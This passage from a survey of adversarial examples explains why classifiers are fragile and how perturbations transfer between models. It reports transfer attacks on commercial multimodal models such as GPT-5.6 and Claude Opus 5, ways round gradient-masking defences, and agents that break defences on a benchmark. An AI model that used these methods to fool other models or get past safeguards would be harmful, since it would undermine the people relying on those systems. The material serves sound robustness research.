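D is the number of pixel values, and p(c | x) is the network's confidence that image x belongs to class c. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise, repeatedly adjust it along the gradient to raise p(c | x), and stop once p(c | x) passes 0.9.

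They measure the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio. This takes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the perpendicular directions in which the samples vary independently, and computes:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the participation ratio is k. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Another estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

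The result was similar for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that matched a caption with a similarity score of at least 0.6, about twice the usual score for a photograph. For "a photo of a bedroom" the participation ratio was above 135,000. It was almost the same for a string of random letters, and the samples for both captions looked like noise to a person. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

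Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. They support this with a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The image has to change by the whole difference in the D − d directions where the ellipsoid is flat, but only enough to reach the surface in the other d directions.

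In their example, D is 3,072 and the semi-axes are evenly spaced from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. For d = 20, the first term is 509 and the second is zero, so the distance is about 22.6. For d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², so the squared distance is about 11. This result is too small because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. With the unequal semi-axes, the squared distance is about 50, as Salvatore and colleagues report, and the distance is about 7.

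This distance is much smaller than 22.6 but still far outside the usual attack budget. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.7. High dimension alone is also not enough to make the distance small. If R were 1, an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions would still be 21.6 away by the formula.

### What the samples measure

Strictly speaking, every such region has full dimension, even in a robust network, because confidence that is above 0.9 at some image stays above 0.9 after any small enough change in any direction. The participation ratio therefore measures how evenly the samples spread out, which depends on how the researchers drew them.

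Starting from noise could inflate the result. Salvatore and colleagues drew up to a million samples, and a million images of unmodified noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly all of its spread. The figure of 3,060 is therefore good evidence that confident "cat" images lie near almost any noise image, but weaker evidence about the shape of the whole region. The researchers repeated the search from photographs and found slightly shorter distances, but they used these runs to compare distances, not dimensions. Samples that stayed close to photographs would probably have had a much lower participation ratio.

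The same problem affects their main evidence, a comparison of 18 CIFAR-10 networks with published robustness scores. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust, and their regions were farther from noise. Salvatore and colleagues present the link with distance as a separate confirmation of their hypothesis, but a longer search moves the samples farther from their random starting points, which by itself could lower the ratio. The 90% confidence threshold may also contribute. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are typically 60–70% confident on the images they get right, so the threshold selects unusually extreme images for the robust networks.

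The correlation also doesn't show which property causes the other. Adversarial training could make a network robust and shrink its confident regions as a side effect. A better test would be to shrink the regions without using adversarial examples and then attack the network.

For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140, produced samples that people could recognise as horses, dogs and deer. This finding is harder to attribute to the sampling, because the search started from noise and used no photographs, so the shapes must have come from the network's gradients.

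### Using only part of the evidence

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the adversarial robustness of networks with that of the best possible classifier, instead of with their robustness to noise. They developed a hypothesis from *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) that classifiers are fragile because they reduce a large input to a few numbers. Their simplest case has d classes with one example each, and every example is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution. The examples are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest one tolerates any perturbation up to half that distance. Gao and colleagues proved that a linear network fitted to the same examples can fail after a perturbation whose length does not grow with d,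 so its robustness is only about 1/√d of the optimum.

With d = 10,000, the nearest-example classifier tolerates a perturbation of about 71, while a few units are enough to fool the network. The theorem assumes that the network's output for each class is exactly 1 on that class's example and 0 on all the others. To be 0 on the 9,999 other examples, the output cannot depend on any direction in which they lie. The part of its own example outside those directions is only about 1 unit long, compared with 100 for the whole example, and the attacker only has to cancel that part.

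The theorem assumes random data and a linear network, although Gao and colleagues also prove a version with two classes and 2ᵈ examples. For nonlinear networks, they give a local result and a more general argument. Both compare the network's gradient with the direct line to the nearest input of another class. If the angle between the gradient and that line is θ, the network's robustness is multiplied by roughly |cos θ|, as it was for the tilted boundaries Tanay and Griffin described.

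Their ImageNet test is too small to establish a root cause. It used four photographs of English springers, and an attack got them classified as Afghan hounds with perturbations about 6% to 8% as large as the supposed optimum. That optimum was half the distance to the closest photograph of an Afghan hound, but a person might see an Afghan hound after a much smaller change. The perturbations were also almost the same length for all four photographs, between 5.80 and 5.87, so the attack may not have found the shortest ones.

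### More data and more parameters

If robust classifiers exist, training may have too few examples to find them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust classification can require far more data than ordinary classification. They assumed two classes, each normally distributed around its own average, and an attacker with an L∞ budget. In this setting, a single example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as √d, where d is the number of input values. Small errors in each coordinate of the estimated class averages can cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them add up. The network with squaring units behaved similarly when it had only a million training points.

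Bubeck and Sellke argued in 2021 that robustness also requires more parameters. A network can fit N training examples with roughly N parameters, but they proved that fitting them smoothly, so that small changes in the input change the output little, takes roughly N·d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 dimensions each, that is about 150 million. The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the network's training error is below the noise level, and that the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric condition like the one behind the sphere theorem. Localised images may not satisfy this condition in all 3,072 dimensions. If only about 20 dimensions counted, the requirement would fall to about a million parameters. The result gives only a minimum, so a network with enough parameters can still be fragile.

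### Which explanations fit together

Gao and colleagues present their account as a rival to the one based on non-robust features. In a University of Iowa (2026) announcement, co-author Ziqing Lu says fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data". But the short leftover piece in their theorem is a non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. Gao and colleagues differ from Ilyas and colleagues in arguing that removing this piece from the data would be a mistake, because it belongs to a larger, robust pattern.

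Salvatore and colleagues also doubt that non-robust features are enough to explain adversarial examples, because robust networks have confident regions that are narrower in thousands of directions, not just in a few. But a network that no longer relies on faint patterns would also stop becoming confident after faint changes to noise, so its samples would look much like the ones they found. Near-linearity is compatible with all of this, since it only makes the sensitive directions easy to find. Shortages of data or parameters could explain why training doesn't remove those directions.

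The claim that every image classifier must be fragile does not fit with the other explanations, which describe faults that a better classifier could avoid. The claim requires classes that spread widely through the space of possible images, and the evidence from photographs and human vision is against this.

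## Why an example made for one model fools another

Classifiers trained separately share many of the faults that adversarial examples exploit, although they could have quite different faults if these were ones a better classifier could avoid. An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one the attacker used to make it. The second model may have a different architecture, different training data or both. Transfer is untargeted if the second model gives any wrong answer, and targeted if it gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose, which is much harder to achieve.

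### The first measurements

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues measured untargeted transfer among six MNIST classifiers. For each classifier, they computed perturbations just large enough to make it misclassify every training image, then tested the others on the altered images. The table shows the error rates for five of the six. Two are linear classifiers, one trained with a weak penalty on large weights and the other with a strong one. Two are neural networks with two hidden layers, which have 100 units each in one network and 200 each in the other. The last is a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. Distortion is again the root-mean-square change per pixel.

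| Images | Distortion | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, strong penalty | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Made for linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Made for linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Made for network, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
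| Made for network, 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Made for autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| With random noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Examples made for the linear classifier with the strong penalty raised the error rate of both neural networks from zero to almost half. Examples made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors in the larger one, and the linear classifier with the strong penalty did no worse on them than on unaltered images. The larger network's examples fooled the smaller network three times as often as the smaller network's examples fooled the larger.

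Much of the difference comes from distortion, the size of the change made to the image. The strong penalty keeps the weights small, so an attacker has to change the image more to move the score. The resulting examples have more than twice the distortion of those made for the smaller network. Examples made for the other linear classifier had a distortion of only 0.062, and the neural networks misclassified at most 3.9% of them. But a large distortion alone has little effect, as random noise with a distortion of 0.3 caused at most 5% errors in the networks. The second model is often sensitive to changes in the same direction as the first, but the change has to be larger to fool it.

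Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether transfer depends on shared training images. They split the MNIST training set into two halves, trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and trained a third network on the second. At a distortion of about 0.06, examples made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other, compared with about 2% on unaltered test images. Scaling the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1 raised these rates to between 22% and 50%. Between the two networks trained on the same half, the rates reached 96% and 98%. Random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%. Shared training images therefore increase transfer, but networks also learn something that both halves have in common.

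### Similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that ordinary neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, so networks that resemble it should be sensitive to input changes in the same directions and tend to give the same wrong label.

To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to two shallow classifiers, a linear softmax classifier and a nonlinear RBF network. The softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label for 54.6% of these images, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. The two classifiers also had different overall error rates, so it is fairer to compare each with the maxout network only on images that both misclassified. On those images, the softmax classifier gave the same label as the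 maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

There are nine wrong digits, so random agreement would be about 11%, and even the RBF network agreed far more often than that. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the network's behaviour has a strong linear component. The agreement could also come from the digits themselves, since a distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer.

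*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, cites a finding that different ImageNet models do not have similar weights, and suggests that the similarity may hold only for simpler data such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because two networks can compute the same function with different weights. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, worked out what follows for attacks. Their first network turns an input x into a list of internal values φ(x) and outputs the weighted sum w·φ(x). The second multiplies the internal values by an invertible matrix Q⁻¹ and adjusts the weights to compensate:

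(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

The outputs are equal for every input, so any perturbation of x has the same effect on both networks. If an attacker could instead add a perturbation δ to the internal values, the first output would change by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best choice against the first network, the second change is as likely to help the network as to harm it, and is typically about 1/√H as large as the first, where H is the number of internal values.

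Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Perturbations of the images worked almost as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, while perturbations of the internal values rarely carried over, with occasional exceptions in the first layer. Transfer therefore requires models to respond to inputs in similar ways, but not to store what they have learned in the same way.

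### Shared features and nearby boundaries

Separately trained models may respond alike to an adversarial example because they learn the same non-robust features. A perturbation that reverses one of these features should then fool every model that relies on it. New networks trained on the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues learned to recognise ordinary objects, which supports this explanation. The explanation is also compatible with the one based on similar weights, since models that rely on the same features would resemble the same linear classifier.

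Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many harmful directions two models share. For each image, they looked for perpendicular perturbations that would each cause an error on their own. If the loss is roughly linear around the image, the largest possible number of them is:

k = (ε‖g‖/γ)²

rounded down, and never more than the number of input values. Here ε is the L2 norm of each perturbation, ‖g‖ is the length of the input gradient, and γ is the rise in loss needed for an error. A step along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖. If that is five times as much as the attacker needs, she has 25 separate directions to choose from.

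Using perturbations with an L2 norm of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions per image for a fully connected MNIST network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, the average was only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 also fooled the second network, although random mixtures still fooled it 63% of the time. These counts depend on the large norm, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, about three times the distortion of most of the 2013 examples.

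They also measured the distance from each image to a model's decision boundary, and the gap between two models' boundaries along the same direction. For most pairs drawn from a logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network, the gap was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary. This held in adversarial directions, towards images of other classes and in random directions. For two neural networks, the average distance to the boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would therefore typically cross both boundaries, which fits the large effect of stretching the 2013 perturbations.

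Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap only to 0.63. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a similar result in 2014 with a network trained on FGSM examples. It misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for an ordinary network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when attacked directly. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made for the adversarially trained one.

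### Fragile models that do not share errors

If any two accurate but fragile models had to share adversarial examples, a defence could stop transferred attacks only by also stopping attackers with full knowledge of the model. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether such models must share them, using MNIST 3s and 7s. They first moved every image a distance of 4 towards the other class, parallel to the line between the average 3 and the average 7. This attack needs data but no model. It reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They proved that, under certain conditions, the shift also fools models that use more complex features. The quadratic classifier met these conditions, but the convolutional network did not.

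They then constructed a case in which transfer fails. They changed two pixels in the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A quadratic classifier can tell the classes apart by multiplying the two values, while a linear one cannot. Both remained easy to fool, the linear classifier by the usual perturbations and the quadratic one by changes to the signs of the central pixels. Neither kind of perturbation fooled the other classifier, although on the original images more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between them. The data are artificial, but Nakkiran's perturbations of real photographs, which fooled one network but not others trained on the same data, also suggest that transfer depends on models using the same features and that fragility alone does not guarantee it.

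A defender might therefore be able to stop transferred examples without stopping an attacker who knows the model. *PubDef* (2023) proposes training a classifier on examples made for a few publicly available models. It tests this defense against 264 attacks, which combine 24 source models with 11 algorithms, and concludes that a few attacks are enough to represent the rest. But *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that full test coverage might require finding every region of adversarial examples that the target shares with some other model, which may be infeasible. A defense that works against examples made for public models also might not work against an attacker who trains her own model.

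### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker who cannot inspect a model can train a substitute for the same task, compute adversarial examples for the substitute, and send them to the real target. If she has no labelled data, she can submit inputs to the target and use its outputs as labels, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files. In 2016 and 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed that this works against commercial online classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if the substitute is a close enough copy, she can exploit any weakness that an attacker with full knowledge of the target could. A defence that relies on models having different features would then fail.

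Yanpei Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that adversarial examples for large image classifiers often caused errors in other models but seldom produced the attacker's chosen label. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the model gives any of 999 wrong labels, whereas a targeted attack must produce one specific label, and the attacker can't see the model's decision boundaries. Liu and colleagues improved the results by computing each perturbation against several models at once, which favours directions that the models share. The gap between the two kinds of attack has not closed. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 29.54% for its targeted attack and 63.99% for its untargeted one.

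### Commercial multimodal models in 2026

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Many such models first pass an image through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers. Attackers can download encoders such as CLIP, so they no longer have to train a substitute. They perturb a photograph until several of these encoders represent it much like an unrelated target image, then ask a commercial model to describe the perturbed photograph.

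In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues tested five recent commercial models in August 2026. They used 1,000 pairs of photographs and target images, changing the photographs by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, twice the common limit of 8. Each model described both the perturbed photograph and the target image. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or higher counted as success.

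| Model | Attack by Jia and colleagues | Better of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

Among slightly older models, the attack had succeeded on the same image pairs 69.6% of the time against GPT-5.5, 82.2% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.6% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhat harder to fool, but Google's was not. The choice of attack matters more than the version of the model. Two older methods succeeded less than 1% of the time on all six older commercial models that Jia and colleagues tested, so a low success rate in one experiment is weak evidence that a model is robust.

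Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, measured how such rates depend on the size of the change and the number of encoders used to design it. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, their attack succeeded on average 4.0% of the time with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, 28.3% with 8, 60.0% with 16 and 80.0% with 32. With one encoder instead of three, the rates for the individual models fell to between 6% and 23%. Gupta and colleagues had found no benefit from attacking more models at once, but their networks all had the same architecture, so one could represent the others well.

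The success rate depends just as much on how success is defined. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 75.4% when Yuan and colleagues required a similarity of 0.3, 44.5% at 0.5 and 3.8% at 0.9. Most successful attacks on this model therefore produced a description that shared something with the target, such as its main subject, without matching it closely.

Letting the commercial models reason before answering changed the attack's success rates by less than three percentage points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation corrupts the visual information before reasoning begins. Their attack had its lowest success rate, 28.0%, on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Even that may be an overestimate, because four weak attacks that scored 0% to 2% on every other model scored 9% to 16% on Gemma. This suggests that GPT-4o sometimes judged Gemma's descriptions similar when the attack had not worked.

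Filtering the image first helped only partly. Jia and colleagues tried six filters on their six older commercial models, using 100 image pairs. The attack's average success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression and to 58.7% with the most effective filter, a network trained to remove perturbations. The attack was not adapted to the filters, so the filtered rates may be too low. However, the researchers had also used 100 pairs to choose their settings, and the unfiltered rate on the full 1,000 pairs was only 75.0%.

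Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the target while making the images. When they used the target's answers to choose which parts of an image to change, the best rate was 97%. Both figures are maximums, so they don't show how much the queries helped on average.

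Untargeted results for captions can be harder to interpret. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of 67.71% on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o, both older models. The paper counts an attack as successful when CLIP's similarity score for the image and the caption falls below a threshold, and it averages the success rates over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40. A correct caption for an ordinary photograph typically scores about 0.3, so some correct captions probably count as successes at the higher thresholds.

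Attacks with full access to open models give a rough idea of what an attacker loses by relying on transfer. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, while it answered questions about pictures. Its accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 76.8% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. With no limit on the changes, it still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Either the attack was weak or many of the questions could be answered without the picture.

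Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, used full access to three open models to degrade their descriptions with changes of only about 0.5 to 1.3 brightness levels. The transferred attack by Yuan and colleagues almost always failed at 4 levels. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the first attack only had to make the description worse, while the transferred attack had to produce a particular description.

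## Robust accuracy and how it is measured

A failed attack is hard to interpret, because a weak attack on a fragile model can give the same result as a strong attack on a robust one. The definition of robust accuracy avoids this difficulty by not mentioning any particular attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model f classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. With an L∞ budget of ε, an image x with the correct label y counts only if:

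f(x + δ) = y for every δ with all |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

Nobody can check every δ for an image with 3,072 pixel values, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. A successful attack shows that an image fails the definition, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, certificates show that robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, and attacks show that it is at most 32.64%. The other networks on that list have only the upper bound.

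Each figure also holds for only one norm and one budget. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness tests, reports that ten CIFAR-10 classifiers scored 23.5 percentage points lower on average when the test covered several norms and took the worst result.

### Training against the strongest attack available

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on its own adversarial examples. They kept generating new FGSM versions of the training images as the weights changed, and trained on these together with the originals. On MNIST, this reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, which seemed to solve most of the problem.

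Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness against PGD. FGSM produces a very narrow range of altered images, and a network can learn to handle only those. It can also learn the sharply curved loss surface that Qin and colleagues later measured. With a small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for one-step training to work.

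Testing with FGSM alone is misleading for the same reason. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with ε = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate against such an attacker.

They wrote adversarial training as a minimum over the weights θ of a maximum over the perturbations δ:

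min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the maximum by finding the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low on those perturbed images. If the trainer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the budget.

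The trainer can only approximate the maximum, and Mądry and colleagues did this with PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at that point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

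For the earlier three-pixel image, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), with ε = 0.08 and α = 0.03, PGD might start from the random point (0.53, 0.16, 0.81). Each round darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. After three rounds the image is (0.44, 0.25, 0.81), and the classifier still labels it A. The fourth round would take the first pixel to 0.41, beyond the ε limit, so PGD brings it back to 0.42, and the label changes to B. FGSM would have reached the same values for the first two pixels in one step, because that classifier, unlike a network, is linear.

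The trainer then updates the weights as if the altered image were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, since ReLU networks have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

PGD could also have missed much worse perturbations. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but they raised the loss to almost the same level, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better. Rare, isolated perturbations that raise the loss far more could still exist, but the experiments showed that they would be hard to find with PGD.

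Robust classification also needed larger networks. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the ordinary task. The main CIFAR-10 network was ten times wider than a standard one. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and, with ε = 8/255, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. RobustBench lists 44.04% for a version of this network under a stronger set of attacks from 2020. The upper bound on robust accuracy has hardly moved since 2017, which is good evidence that the original figure was close to the true value.

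On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the network classified 93.2% of images correctly against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps each, counting an image as fooled if any run succeeded. Its accuracy fell sharply once ε was slightly above the value used in training.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence masks the gradient if it makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves in place the errors that the gradient would have led to. The neural networks that seemed to resist evasion in the early PDF experiments did this by accident. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found three ways in which newer defences masked gradients by design, and a way to get around each one.

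Some defences include a step with no usable gradient. For example, a defence may clean each image with a function g, such as JPEG compression, before the classifier f sees it. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can run g as usual but ignore it when she computes the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step is then slightly wrong, but the attack still succeeds over many steps. Other defences alter the image at random, so the gradient is different every time, and the attacker averages it over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of another variable to avoid following the gradient through the whole chain.

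Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks that stayed within each defence's stated threat model broke six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% at about half the perturbation budget.

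Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking. A one-step attack may beat one with many steps, or an attacker who sees only the model's outputs may beat one with full access to the model. Random guessing may find errors that a gradient attack missed. An attack with no limit on the perturbation may fail, though it should always succeed because the attacker can replace the whole image. Any of these results suggests that the attack isn't working properly.

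Nicholas Carlini describes an extreme case in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence published at a leading security conference had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When he ran the attack that came with its code, accuracy on the images he tested rose to 100%. An attack that raises accuracy is following the gradient in the wrong direction, so he changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

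By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence tested it with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether this had solved the problem. Their attacks succeeded against all thirteen, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole field, but they reported every defence they had first selected.

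Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adjusting it for the new one. Others had maximized a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have failed to find an adversarial example. Several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because they masked the gradient and so weakened the attack used in training.

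Adaptive attacks have also weakened more recent defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that they got past all 12 of the language-model defences it tested. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways of cleaning the images that AI agents see on shopping pages. JPEG compression and added noise lost most of their apparent robustness when the attacker knew the cleaning method. Robust accuracy fell from 45% to 30% for one more elaborate method and from 25% to 10% for another, though these figures are rough because the test used only 20 pages.

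### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make weak tests less common. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on the gaps between class scores, which still gives a useful gradient when the network is very confident. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that each search has run long enough, and the variety of its attacks.

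RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, flags results that may be unreliable, and lowers a score when someone finds a better attack. One entry added an operation called MeanSparse to the network that led the CIFAR-10 list, which raised its score from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that ignored the new operation when computing gradients erased this apparent gain by reducing the score to 73.10%. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers transferred attacks from the network it was based on. A third used k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and makes the gradient erratic. Its score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the attack made more attempts. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

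A fixed set of attacks therefore works well for testing ordinary adversarial training, whose gradients are usable, but poorly for a defence with an unusual component. Automated checks can help to identify defences that mask gradients. The tool in *Auto-ART* flagged 11 of 12 set-ups that its developers knew to do so. But smooth progress during an attack doesn't show how robust a network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks trained on pictures of clothing and found that the loss rose in much the same way for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies.

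### AI agents that test defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each has to be tailored to the defence. AI agents can now do some of this tailoring. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the paper and code for a defence and asked for a program that breaks it. It has 51 implementations from published research and 24 that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course versions and 37% of the research versions. Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the research versions, broke 30% of them.

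The course versions implement real defences from the literature, so much of the difference probably comes from untidy research code. Carlini and colleagues couldn't get most of the published code to run after a few hours of work on each implementation. A model might also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but they found that giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its results.

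Those models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably score higher. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that agents had devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. If agents become reliable at this, developers will have less excuse for testing their defences only against standard attacks.

### The best results so far

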